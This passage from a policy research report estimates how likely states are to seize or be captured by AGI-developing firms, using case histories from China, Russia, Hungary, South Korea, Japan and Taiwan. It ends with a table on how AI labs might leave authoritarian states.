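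Cheng and Lim's most original evidence is contracts that forbid Chinese AI companies from training their products on government surveillance data. Other researchers had argued that the companies benefit from police contracts because they can train on this data. When the facial-recognition company Yitu supplied a railway police department, it had to return and delete all the data. It also had to hand over the source code, technical documents and development tools it had made for the project, and keep no copies. A contract for Huawei to run government cloud services in Sichuan set a penalty of 30% of the contract's value for breaking similar rules on data.

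These limits protect only the government. The Yitu contract gave the police everything they would need to run and change the system without its maker. A similar contract for a version of an AGI could give a ministry effective control of that version through an ordinary sale. The contracts also suggest that the chance of capture in China is low, because officials take care to stop suppliers from keeping state data or code.

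The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different situations. A city that wants a robotics industry has little reason to threaten companies when it can pay them. The Party's leaders would behave differently if a private company had a system that could help someone overthrow them. Subsidies show that the state prefers paying companies to threatening them when their aims roughly agree, but they are poor evidence of what it would do when those aims conflict.

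Some evidence already suggests that companies respond to signals about sensitive subjects. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. Observers saw this as a sign of a more cautious official approach to technology diplomacy, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). Nobody has shown that officials ordered the refusals, and the companies had good commercial reasons to avoid the meetings.

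### What this implies for the takeover chance

Ownership, party committees and contracts mainly make it more likely that officials hear about an AGI early and can act without a public seizure. They do little to raise the state's chance of success once it decides to take the AGI, because that chance was already close to 1. They support a takeover chance, q, of at least 0.9 for the best-known labs.

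The probability q that the state would take control of a lab is probably highest for Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance. Zhipu has government shareholders, public-sector customers and reported contact with a military unit. Alibaba and ByteDance have long-established Party committees and many regulated businesses through which officials could punish them. If the state had a 97% chance of trying to take control and a 98% chance of succeeding once it tried, q would be about 0.95.

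DeepSeek and Moonshot seem slightly more likely than the other three labs to keep a secret, because each has a dominant founder and because the state failed to stop either from sending sensitive requests to Anthropic until Anthropic exposed them. With a 92% chance of an attempt, q would be about 0.9 for these two labs. In the hypothetical autocracy with a state risk of 60% and a firm risk of 30%, the total risk under private control would be 57% for these two labs and 58.5% for the other three. This 1.5-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

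A lab that officials had barely noticed, like DeepSeek before 2025, would have a much better chance of staying independent, and its q might be nearer 0.6. But such a lab would find it hard to build an AGI unnoticed, since it would need a great deal of money and computing power, much of which now comes from companies and governments that answer to the Party. It would also have to avoid attracting attention by releasing anything impressive along the way. Liang, for example, was at a meeting with Xi within a month of releasing R1.

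## How Russia brought oligarchs and technology firms under the state

Russia's big private owners started from a much stronger position than China's AI companies, which developed under a party that already controlled the courts and the police. In the mid-1990s a few of these owners had enough money and airtime to help decide who governed Russia, and the Kremlin took most of a decade to bring them under control. Russia therefore offers evidence about the capture chance, c, as well as the takeover chance, q.

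### When business owners had a hold on the state

In 1995 President Boris Yeltsin's government was short of cash and faced an election the next summer. It borrowed from Russian banks and gave them shares in large state companies as security, a scheme known as loans for shares. If the government did not repay, the bank could sell the shares, and the buyer was usually a company linked to the bank. Some banks ran the auctions they won. Vladimir Potanin's bank obtained 38% of the metals company Norilsk Nickel for a loan of about $170 million, and Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank obtained 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million. The twelve auctions raised less than $900 million for the state, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016).

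Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees with critics that the execution of the loans-for-shares sales looked corrupt, but finds that most prices were in line with international practice. The sales mattered more because they gave the new owners a stake in Yeltsin's re-election. The Moscow Times' *Auctions were loans for buddies* pointed out at the time that the government could buy the shares back until September 1996, after the election. The Communists were campaigning to renationalise industry, so the new owners could expect to keep their companies only if Yeltsin won. Anatoly Chubais, who designed the sales, later defended them by saying that the Communists would otherwise have taken the presidency.

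The owners paid for much of Yeltsin's campaign, which spent many times the legal limit, and used their television channels to support him. He won the run-off in July 1996 with 54% of the vote. Potanin then became first deputy prime minister, and Boris Berezovsky, who had interests in cars, oil and television, became deputy secretary of the Security Council.

Berezovsky's hold over ORT, the main television channel, comes closest to capture as the formula defines it. The state owned 51% of ORT, but Berezovsky had allies in its management and largely decided what it broadcast. A state-owned AI system might have come under private control in the same way. But the oligarchs never commanded the army or the police, and they soon fell out with each other. When Potanin's consortium won a stake in the telecoms company Svyazinvest in 1997, Berezovsky and the media owner Vladimir Gusinsky used their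 channels to attack the ministers who had run the sale.

### From television to Yukos

Vladimir Putin, who became president in May 2000, dealt with the television owners first. Within days, armed police raided Gusinsky's media group, whose channel NTV had criticised the war in Chechnya. Prosecutors jailed Gusinsky for three days in June. In July, in return for an end to the prosecution, he agreed to sell the group to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom for $300 million and the cancellation of debts. He then left Russia and renounced the deal, but Gazprom used the group's debts to take over NTV in April 2001. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the authorities had used detention to make Gusinsky sell. Berezovsky also went abroad in 2000 and gave up his ORT shares soon afterwards.

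Putin met the other leading owners in July 2000. By most accounts they reached an informal understanding that he would not reopen the privatisations if they stayed out of politics. Khodorkovsky, by then the richest person in Russia, nevertheless financed opposition parties, confronted Putin about corruption at a televised meeting, and discussed selling a large stake in Yukos to an American oil company. Armed officers arrested him at a Siberian airport on 25 October 2003.

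The tax authorities then dismantled Khodorkovsky's oil company, Yukos, without any nationalisation law. Their demands for back taxes eventually passed $20 billion, while a freeze on the company's assets made it hard to pay. On 19 December 2004 the government auctioned about 77% of Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that produced around 60% of Yukos's oil. Baikalfinansgrup, an unknown company from the provincial city of Tver, won with a bid of about $9.35 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought it within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

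In 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge on 17 October 2025, by which time interest had raised the debt above $65 billion (*Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'*, from the Warsaw institute OSW, 2025). The shareholders are still trying to collect. An English court dismissed Russia's objections to enforcement in March 2026 (BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*, 2026). Russia appealed, and the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). Two of the shareholders are also asking Belgian courts for access to Russian assets at the Euroclear depository in Brussels (ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские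 активы в Euroclear*, 2026).

Foreign investors in an AI lab might one day win compensation like this, but only long after the state had used the AGI.

### Why one prosecution was enough

The case against Khodorkovsky rested on practices common among other owners. Most of the great fortunes came from the same disputed privatisations, and companies routinely moved profits through low-tax regions. Prosecutors could have brought a similar case against almost any of these owners, so the others reasonably concluded that Khodorkovsky had been singled out for his politics. Obeying the law from then on would not have protected them, because the alleged offences were in the past.

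Owners also had a financial reason to obey. Suppose an owner worth $5 billion could gain $100 million by defying the Kremlin, but a prosecution would cost the whole fortune. Defiance loses money on average once the chance of prosecution passes 2%, even ignoring the years in prison. Until Russia's richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was arrested in October 2003, an owner might have thought that someone so rich was safe.

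Obedience could also pay very well. In 2005 Roman Abramovich sold the oil company Sibneft to Gazprom for about $13 billion. An owner who protested would have risked losing that kind of reward, while everyone would have shared the benefit, so each had a reason to wait for someone else to object. The main business lobby asked for an explanation of the arrest, but its delegates applauded Putin at their congress three weeks later.

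Because the threat worked, officials seldom had to carry it out. A low number of seizures is therefore poor evidence that q is low.

Seizures have become common since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* cites the anti-corruption expert Ilya Shumanov, who analysed 100 lawsuits brought by prosecutors and valued the assets seized up to March 2025 at about 2.6 trillion rubles ($28 billion). The state took 157 companies in 2024 and another 50 in the first three months of 2025. Loyalty has not always protected owners. In July 2025 a court took the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto from Konstantin Strukov, who sat in a regional parliament for the ruling party.

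### VKontakte changes hands

In 2006 Pavel Durov founded VKontakte, which became Russia's largest social network. During the election protests of December 2011, the security service (FSB) asked him to close opposition groups on the site, and he publicly refused. In April 2013 police searched the company's offices over an alleged traffic accident. That same month the investment fund United Capital Partners bought 48% of the company from Durov's two co-founders.

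Durov sold his own 12% in January 2014 to Ivan Tavrin, an associate of the Kremlin-friendly billionaire Alisher Usmanov. The shares soon passed to Usmanov's Mail.Ru Group. By Durov's account, he had also refused to give the FSB data on the organisers of Ukraine's protests. VKontakte dismissed him as chief executive in April, and he left Russia. Mail.Ru bought the fund's 48% in September for $1.47 billion.

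Every transfer here was a private sale, unlike the break-up of Yukos. It is unclear whether the Kremlin planned each step, but it ended up with a compliant owner.

Usmanov sold the business, now called VK, at the end of 2021 to companies controlled by Yury Kovalchuk, a billionaire friend of Putin. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How the Kremlin Turned Tech Whiz-Kid VK Into a Loss-Making State Corporation*, describes what followed. The new chief executive was Vladimir Kiriyenko, whose father Sergei is the Kremlin's first deputy chief of staff. VK became the main contractor for a "sovereign internet", including Max, a messaging app that sellers must install on imported phones. VK lost a record 96 billion rubles in 2024, and its shareholders had to put in 112 billion the next year. In July 2026 the European Union sanctioned VK, accusing it of spying on users and aiding political repression.

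VK is still formally private, but Kolomychenko compares it to the state defence corporation Rostec because VK's managers now ask which projects the Kremlin might need. VK's revenue grew by 8% in 2025, while revenue at its rival Yandex grew by 32%. State control made VK more obedient but apparently also a worse company, which gives the Kremlin some reason to leave Yandex's managers more freedom.

### Yandex, from golden share to sale

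Yandex runs Russia's leading search engine. In 2008, when it was preparing to list its shares in the United States, officials told its founders that the company was strategically important but had the "wrong" shareholders, meaning Western ones, according to The Bell's *Yandex*. The next year the state-owned bank Sberbank acquired a golden share, which let it block a major change of ownership. Yandex listed on Nasdaq in 2011.

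In 2019 a member of parliament proposed a bill to limit foreign holdings in Russian internet companies to less than half. Yandex responded in November by offering to transfer the golden share to a new Public Interest Foundation, and the bill's author promptly withdrew the bill. The foundation could stop anyone from acquiring more than 10% of the votes (RFE/RL's *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure*). It could also nominate two of the 12 directors and veto transfers of important intellectual property, changes to the policy on Russian users' data, and partnerships with foreign governments (Meduza's *So we aren't shaken* (2019)). In some circumstances it could temporarily replace the head of the Russian company.

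A model's trained parameters are intellectual property, so these powers would let the foundation stop Yandex from selling or moving an AGI abroad, but would not let it tell engineers how to train one. The state would need the kind of influence it already had over Yandex's news service to do that.

For years, Yandex complied under threat of fines with official demands about which publications could appear in its news listings, according to VOA. The effect became clear after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On the fourth day of the war, Tonya Samsonova, who ran another Yandex service, found that her father in Moscow did not know Russian troops were bombing Ukraine (Reiter, 2022, *Toxic assets*). DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022) found that the search engine also promoted state media and demoted or removed content critical of the Kremlin.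 Yandex denied being complicit in censorship.

In August 2022 Yandex agreed to sell its news service and homepage to VK. "We are buying our freedom," a source close to Yandex said (Cyprus Mail, *Russia tightens grip on media as Yandex sells homepage news*, 2022). The sale reduced Yandex's political exposure by giving VK, Kovalchuk's company, one of the most-read news pages in the country.

The rest of Yandex took two years to sell. Russia required departing foreign owners to accept at least 50% off the market price. In February 2024 the Dutch parent company agreed to sell the Russian businesses, which earned more than 95% of its revenue, for 475 billion rubles, or about $5.2 billion. The parent's market value had recently averaged $10.2 billion, according to Interfax's *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles*. When the sale closed in July, the price was around $5.4 billion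 in cash and shares (Marrow, *Yandex NV finalises $5.4 billion deal to sell Russian businesses*).

The buyers of Yandex were a fund of senior managers, a subsidiary of the oil company Lukoil, the technology investor Alexander Chachava, the former Gazprom manager Alexander Ryazanov, and Pavel Prass, who ran a share registrar. The Bell reported that Sergei Kiriyenko oversaw the search for them. Two sources for its article *Yandex gets a new set of owners* believed that some of the buyers were standing in for other people, and Prass was a longtime associate of Kovalchuk. This suggests that there may be hidden owners, but nobody has publicly proved who they are.

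By July 2025 the managers held 16.3% of Yandex, Chachava's structure 16.03% and a company called Catalytic People 9.89%, according to Yandex (2025). Reuters traced Catalytic People's stake to Potanin, who won Norilsk Nickel in the 1990s and joined the government that was selling him state property. He now holds a minority stake in a company whose ownership a Kremlin-approved foundation can veto. Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex* reported that the foundation kept its golden share through the sale.

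The Dutch parent kept four smaller businesses in cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and education, and renamed itself Nebius. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, who had condemned the war from Israel, went with them. In September 2025 Microsoft signed a contract with Nebius for $17.4 billion of AI computing power, more than three times what the buyers had paid for all of Yandex's Russian operations.

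### Who controls Russian AI

Russia is a long way from building AGI. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts all Russian companies' combined AI hardware budget at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, against more than $600 billion of capital spending by four American firms. The leading Russian developers are Yandex and Sber (formerly Sberbank). Yandex says it began training its Alice AI model from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen. Sber's GigaChat is the only major Russian model journalists found that was not built on Qwen, though its developers took inspiration from DeepSeek.

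The state would control an AGI at state-owned Sber from the start, so q applies to Yandex but not to Sber. Two changes in 2026 made it harder for a private owner of Yandex to stay independent.

In February Putin created a presidential commission on AI. Its members include the defence minister, the FSB director, Putin's former bodyguard Alexei Dyumin, Sber's chief executive German Gref and the former Yandex executive Tigran Khudaverdyan (Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026)). It is meant to coordinate government bodies and "neutralize" AI risks. The commission gives the security services a regular place in AI policy, though it has no known power to direct a company's training runs.

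In July Putin signed Russia's first dedicated AI law. From March 2027 it will recognise "sovereign" models, which a Russian company develops entirely itself, and "national" models, which may use foreign open-source parts. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that for both, the Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality, must control more than half the votes in the developer. The model must also run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure the government will write.

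Developers do not have to seek either status, but refusing it could put them at a disadvantage. The government may reserve some uses, such as state information systems, for approved models (Interfax 2026). Developers of approved models can also train on government data, under rules that the security agencies must agree to (Life.ru, *Путин подписал закон о разработке и внедрении ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026). The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, expects at least two sovereign models to register next spring (Profile, *Шадаев*, 2026).

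The voting rule could give officials extra power over Yandex, which has no majority shareholder. Yandex might not qualify unless officials count several Russian shareholders together, so it has a strong reason not to upset the officials who will interpret the law.

### The case that managers still bargain

Some evidence suggests that the Kremlin negotiates with technology managers because it needs them. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that in the 2019 talks over Yandex's foundation, Gref and the former finance minister Alexei Kudrin argued for keeping the company private, and security officials reluctantly agreed. Yandex's managers kept their special shareholder rights after the 2024 sale and still run the business. The government also softened the AI law after companies objected, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An early draft covered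 the whole AI market, while the final version concentrates on large models.

The managers have bargaining power because the state lacks their skills. The Kremlin could have nationalised Yandex in 2022, but many engineers had already left, and a seizure might have driven out more and led to losses like VK's.

But the managers won concessions mostly on the form of control. Kudrin and Gref kept Yandex private by giving the foundation its veto rights, and Putin personally approved the arrangement. Kudrin later planned to sell Yandex to some 20 billionaires, until Andrei Kostin, the head of the state bank VTB, objected (Russia.Post). No manager in these cases successfully refused something that Putin strongly wanted. AGI would also weaken the managers' position, because losing engineers would do much less damage if a system could do their work.

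### How Hungary differed under Orbán

In a hybrid regime, the government and friendly magnates can depend on each other for years. While Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, public contracts helped make Lőrinc Mészáros, a former gas fitter from Orbán's home village, the richest person in the country. In 2018 pro-government owners donated more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. In 2023 the technology company 4iG bought 51% of Vodafone's Hungarian business, and the state bought the other 49%.

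Lajos Simicska's career shows how Hungary's treatment of oligarchs differed from Russia's. Simicska, an old friend of Orbán and a former treasurer of the ruling party, Fidesz, controlled construction firms and much of the pro-Fidesz press. After he broke with Orbán in 2015, his companies lost state contracts and advertising, but he stayed free and used his media to support the opposition. He closed his newspaper and sold his companies only after Fidesz won again in 2018. In Russia, by contrast, Khodorkovsky was in prison within months of his televised clash with Putin.

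Simicska had failed to bring down Fidesz, but voters did so in April 2026, when Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated it after promising to recover public wealth from Orbán's circle. Hungary therefore no longer fits the pattern that made it a useful comparison, although the election did not itself transfer the magnates' property. If a magnate had controlled an AGI, he might have kept it after his patrons lost office, or used it to keep them in power.

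### What this implies for q and c

For Russia in 1996, a c of about 0.4 seems reasonable because magnates had captured a state television channel and entered the government. A q of about 0.3 also seems reasonable because the state could rarely force a large company to obey. With the risks invented earlier for a hybrid regime (S of 0.5 and F of 0.4), private control would have been safer by 3 percentage points.

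A q of about 0.95 seems reasonable for Yandex today, the same as for Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance. A c of about 0.03 seems right while Putin rules, because magnates such as Kovalchuk hold their assets with his consent and could hardly keep an AGI from him. With these values and the risks from the invented autocracy, private control would be safer by only 0.6 points. Hungary under Orbán probably fell between these cases, with q near 0.6 and c near 0.3, as in the earlier hybrid example.

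Russia moved most of the way from the first pair of numbers to the second in about eight years, under the same constitution and with many of the same owners. It did so because the president controlled the prosecutors and was willing to use them. Under a weak successor, or during a struggle over the succession, c could rise again just as quickly, and a magnate with friends inside Sber or the security services might then gain control of a state-built AGI.

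## How South Korea, Taiwan and Japan share control between state and firms

In Russia, business owners keep their companies by obeying whoever controls the prosecutors. Governments in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan also spent decades telling private companies what to build, sometimes with similar threats. But all three are now democracies, where voters can dismiss a government and courts can jail a company chairman. Their history helps show whether a state and its companies can work closely without endangering the public.

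### The developmental state

A developmental state picks industries to promote, directs credit to them and sets export targets, while the companies stay in private hands. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the idea famous in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. He argued that Japan grew quickly because a small elite of officials planned for the long term and politicians mostly let them. These officials seldom needed legal orders. They decided which companies got foreign currency to import machinery, and they gave "administrative guidance", which companies had no legal duty to follow.

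Guidance worked best when officials controlled something a company needed. In 1965 MITI asked steelmakers to cut output, and the president of Sumitomo Metal publicly refused. MITI threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal, and Sumitomo gave in within about two months. MITI also wanted to keep newcomers out of car-making, but Honda launched its first cars in 1963 anyway, and the bill that would have strengthened MITI's powers died in parliament. An AI lab that relies on the government for chips or electricity is in a position more like Sumitomo's than Honda's.

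*Embedded Autonomy* (1995), by the sociologist Peter Evans, compares the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea to explain why such closeness produced growth in some countries and corruption in others. "Embedded autonomy" means that officials are close enough to business to steer it and independent enough that business cannot buy them. Officials who are close but not independent end up serving the companies. Competitive exams and long careers make officials independent, and they learn what is feasible through constant contact with companies.

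In the formula, closeness raises the takeover chance (q) and independence lowers the capture chance (c). Evans also thought that success would weaken the arrangement, because companies that grow strong with the state's help then need it less.

### Credit in South Korea

General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961. The new government arrested leading businessmen for profiteering, released them in return for promises to build factories, and nationalised the commercial banks. After that, officials could decide which companies grew. Cho Yoon Je and Kim Joon-Kyung calculated in a World Bank study that exporters paid about 6% a year on bank loans between 1966 and 1972, while ordinary borrowers paid about 23%. A company that missed its export targets risked losing these cheap loans. Exports rose from $55 million in 1962 to $10 billion in 1977.

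Most of the benefit went to the chaebol, family-controlled conglomerates such as Samsung and Hyundai. The economist Alice Amsden found that the ten largest had sales equal to 15% of national output in 1974 and 67% in 1984. (Sales count some goods more than once, so the chaebol did not produce two-thirds of the economy.)

The families that owned these companies could lose them even without a nationalisation law. In 1985 the government of Chun Doo-hwan, another general who had taken power by force, had banks cut off credit to Kukje, one of the ten largest groups, and then broke it up. Kukje's chairman had reportedly given too little to Chun's favoured causes. South Korea became a democracy in 1987, and in 1993 its new Constitutional Court ruled the break-up unconstitutional, but by then other companies had owned the pieces for years.

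### Shares in Taiwan

Taiwan's government used share ownership as well as credit to influence firms. When the engineer Morris Chang founded the chipmaker TSMC in February 1987, five months before the end of martial law, a government fund provided about 48% of the capital and the Dutch company Philips about 28%. Officials pressed reluctant Taiwanese industrialists to provide most of the rest. A state research institute supplied engineers and the first factory.

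The fund sold shares as the company grew, and now owns about 6% and has one board seat. Foreign investors own most of TSMC. But the government's influence has fallen less than its stake, and as with China's labs, its shareholding is a poor guide to its power. TSMC needs Taiwan's land, water and electricity. It also needs official approval for large investments abroad, and the government uses that requirement to keep the newest production methods in Taiwan.

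### South Korea's national AI model

South Korea now uses a similar method for AI. In June 2025 the government launched a competition to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that companies and public bodies can adapt. The goal is to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*.

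South Korea's science ministry gave five teams computing power and then began eliminating them. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI, which belongs to a games company, and Naver, which runs the country's main search engine. Naver had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen in a model that was supposed to be homegrown. Naver declined to compete for a replacement place, which the start-up Motif Technologies won. In August the ministry dropped Motif too, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, as Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

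Motif formally objected to its elimination from the national AI model project. It had scored 47 on an independent index of model ability, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31), according to Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. In a briefing transcribed by 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done worse on usability and declined to publish a breakdown. The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 advanced chips for six months, worth some 40 billion won ($30 million).

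South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG AI Research before joining the government in 2025. There is no public evidence that Bae favoured LG, and the president's first AI adviser came from Naver, which lost the competition. But a government that recruits from the labs because it needs their knowledge will keep facing suspicions of favouritism, and it can't dispel them with scores that outsiders aren't allowed to see.

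So far, the competition has given officials more power over who gets chips than over what the models do. The requirement that teams build their own models influences training, but Naver could fail to meet it, leave the programme and stay in business.

### From grants to ownership

A much larger project could change this. From March 2027, the government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a frontier AI programme. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 Nvidia chips and 800 billion won to training data. The government would invest the money by buying shares, perhaps in a new company that brings the top developers together. Participants would have to raise matching private funds.

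Ryu describes the future model as a national security and strategic asset. According to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, the goal is to match the best Chinese open-weight models, because Ryu thinks it is unrealistic to compete equally with America's richest companies. The state-owned Korea Development Bank must review the investment, and officials have not decided whether foreigners may take part.

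At a parliamentary hearing in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the total at 16 trillion won, with 11 trillion coming from private investors. Park warned that this could give one group a monopoly and that companies might feel pressured to pay. Bae replied that the government had chosen an open call and shares instead of grants to avoid favouritism, and had not decided whether to set up a new company. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, also reports that Bae admitted officials kept no minutes of some planning meetings.

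If the government invested 5 trillion won in a 16-trillion-won company on the same terms as everyone else, it would own about 31%. With ordinary voting rights, it could usually block changes to the company's charter, which need two-thirds of the votes cast. China's national AI fund, by comparison, started with less than 1% of DeepSeek.

The state also expects services in return for its support. The 2027 budget proposal set aside 250 billion won for a public chatbot that uses Korean models and could serve 10 million people a day (서, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, 2026). The science ministry also plans a model for finding security flaws in public systems (Lee, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, 2026). Companies want the government to buy still more Korean AI (김, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, 2026), which would make the companies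 more dependent on the government.

Parliament has some control over this. The investment comes from a new Future Response Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). Before approving the fund in December, lawmakers cut from 30% to 20% the share of each main spending item that ministers can change without a vote. These items are worth trillions of won, so critics still see the fund as the government's pocket money, writes 임 (2026) in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*. The budget passed by 181 votes to 34. A smaller party complained that the two largest had settled disputed items in private meetings with no transcript, according to 조 (2026) in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*.

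### AI programmes in Japan and Taiwan

Japan spreads its support for AI models more widely. Since 2024, the economy ministry's GENIAC programme has subsidised computing power for many developers, including the start-ups Sakana AI and Preferred Networks. In late 2025 the Japanese press reported a more concentrated plan, which would provide about 1 trillion yen over five years to a new company involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The company would build a large domestic model.

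Japan's government has become an owner in the chip industry. Eight companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded the chipmaker Rapidus in 2022 with 7.3 billion yen, but the state has since promised it well over 1 trillion yen. In 2025 parliament let the government buy shares in Rapidus, and officials planned to take a golden share with a veto over major decisions. Japan's AI law of the same year is much less strict, since it asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalty for refusing.

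Taiwan's government has spent less on models. In 2024 its science council released TAIDE, a Chinese-language model with local knowledge, but built it on Meta's open-weight Llama. Private manufacturers have more computing power. In 2025 Foxconn announced a government-supported AI data centre with 10,000 Nvidia chips. Taiwan's main asset in AI is still TSMC, which does not control what its customers train.

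### Can courts keep the partnership honest?

The best evidence comes from a bribery case. In 2015 Lee Jae-yong, the heir to Samsung, needed shareholders to approve a merger that would strengthen his family's control of the group. The state-run National Pension Service, which owned about 11% of one of the merging companies, voted in favour. Courts found that the health minister had pressed it to do so, and that Lee had paid about 8.7 billion won in bribes to President Park Geun-hye (Park Chung-hee's daughter) and her confidante Choi Soon-sil. Park had also pressed large companies to give 77.4 billion won to two foundations linked to Choi.

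After weeks of mass protests, parliament impeached Park in December 2016. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed her in March 2017, finding among other things that the demands for money had violated the companies' property rights. Park received prison sentences totalling 22 years, and Lee, the head of the country's largest company, went to prison twice over the same scandal.

Neither Park nor Lee served a full sentence. President Moon Jae-in pardoned Park in December 2021. Lee got parole in August 2021, after about a year and a half in custody in total, and a pardon in 2022 so that he could help the economy. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal on separate fraud charges over the merger. His father, Lee Kun-hee, had been convicted twice and pardoned twice, as had Chey Tae-won, who chairs the conglomerate behind SK Telecom, one of the remaining teams in the AI competition.

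The pardons show that courts can punish a chairman without making the company less influential. If Samsung was too important to the economy for its leader to stay in prison, the head of a company with the country's only AGI would have an even stronger case for a pardon. The pension service's vote was also a small case of capture, because it let a private family use a state body's power.

Courts in Japan and Taiwan have also convicted national leaders. A Tokyo court found the former prime minister Tanaka Kakuei guilty in 1983 of taking bribes paid on behalf of the American aircraft maker Lockheed, but he stayed in parliament and remained one of the most powerful people in the ruling party. In Taiwan, the former president Chen Shui-bian went to prison for corruption.

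### The night of martial law

South Korea's institutions faced a harder test on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The army's decree banned political activity and put the media under military control. Some lawmakers climbed fences to get into the building, and all 190 present voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. The cabinet lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for insurrection.

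This is strong evidence that South Korean democracy can defeat a president who attacks it. But the Constitutional Court attributed the quick result partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Military robots that obeyed the president might have cleared the chamber before the vote. AGI could therefore have removed the most important protection that night, even with the same constitution and judges.

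Martial law also lets the state take an AI company's equipment. South Korea's Martial Law Act allows the commander to requisition private property, so a president who kept martial law in force for a few days could have soldiers seize a lab's data centre. A court might later rule against the seizure, but that could take months, and in Kukje's case it took eight years.

### What this implies for q, c and S

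A q of about 0.55 seems reasonable for South Korea today, which is near the middle of the American range. Korean developers depend more on the state for computing power than American labs do, but Naver left the government's programme with no known punishment. For a company in which the state owned 31%, q might be nearer 0.75. The pension service case suggests a c of about 0.15, roughly half the figure for Orbán's Hungary.

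For Japan, q might be about 0.45 and c about 0.1, because officials no longer control credit and foreign currency as they did in the 1960s. Taiwan's q might be slightly higher, since the threat of a Chinese attack would give its government a strong reason to take over an AGI.

South Korea's state risk, S, should be higher than the 5% in the invented democracy, because a president recently tried to rule by force. Suppose S is 10% and the firm risk, F, is still 15%. If q is 0.55 and c is 0.15, the total risk would be about 12% under private control and 11% under state control. The choice between them matters almost as little as in the invented hybrid regime, but South Korea's total risk is much lower because whoever ended up with AGI would face more resistance.

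Under Park Chung-hee, the state and firms worked together at least as closely, but nobody could vote the president out, so the figures for the invented autocracy would fit that period better.

In all three countries, the partnership between state and firms came before democracy, which then gave courts and voters power over it. Johnson traced Japan's industrial planning to the 1920s and the wartime economy, before the democratic constitution of 1947. South Korea's generals agreed to free elections in 1987 after students and office workers filled the streets. The generals could not run a modern economy without these people, and could not be sure that soldiers would fire on the protesters.

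A dictatorship that shared AGI with obedient companies would need fewer workers and soldiers, so it might never have to make that concession. South Korea's path from Park's rule to democracy is therefore weak evidence that China or the Gulf monarchies could follow it after building AGI. This time, South Korea became a democracy before the partnership began. Its elected government is now forming a new partnership with firms around a technology that might let a later president do without soldiers like those who hesitated in 2024.

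## Whether AI founders and firms can leave an authoritarian state

People whom a government cannot easily replace can bargain by threatening to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints are more effective when the person making them could go elsewhere. An AI lab that could move abroad might be able to refuse a demand without winning in court, because the government would lose the lab's researchers, taxes and future models if it insisted. If the lab can't leave, it has to accept the government's terms, which gives the state power over it even without a takeover.

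### What a lab would have to move

A lab can move its people, its company registration, its model weights (the trained parameters) or its shares. Moving one does little to protect the others.

| What leaves | What it takes | What the home state may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| People | Permission to cross the border | Relatives, property and colleagues |
| Registration | Paperwork and a foreign address | Staff, servers and local subsidiaries |
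| Model weights | A network connection or a portable drive | The original copy |
| Shares | A foreign buyer and the approval of regulators | The people and technology that made the shares valuable |
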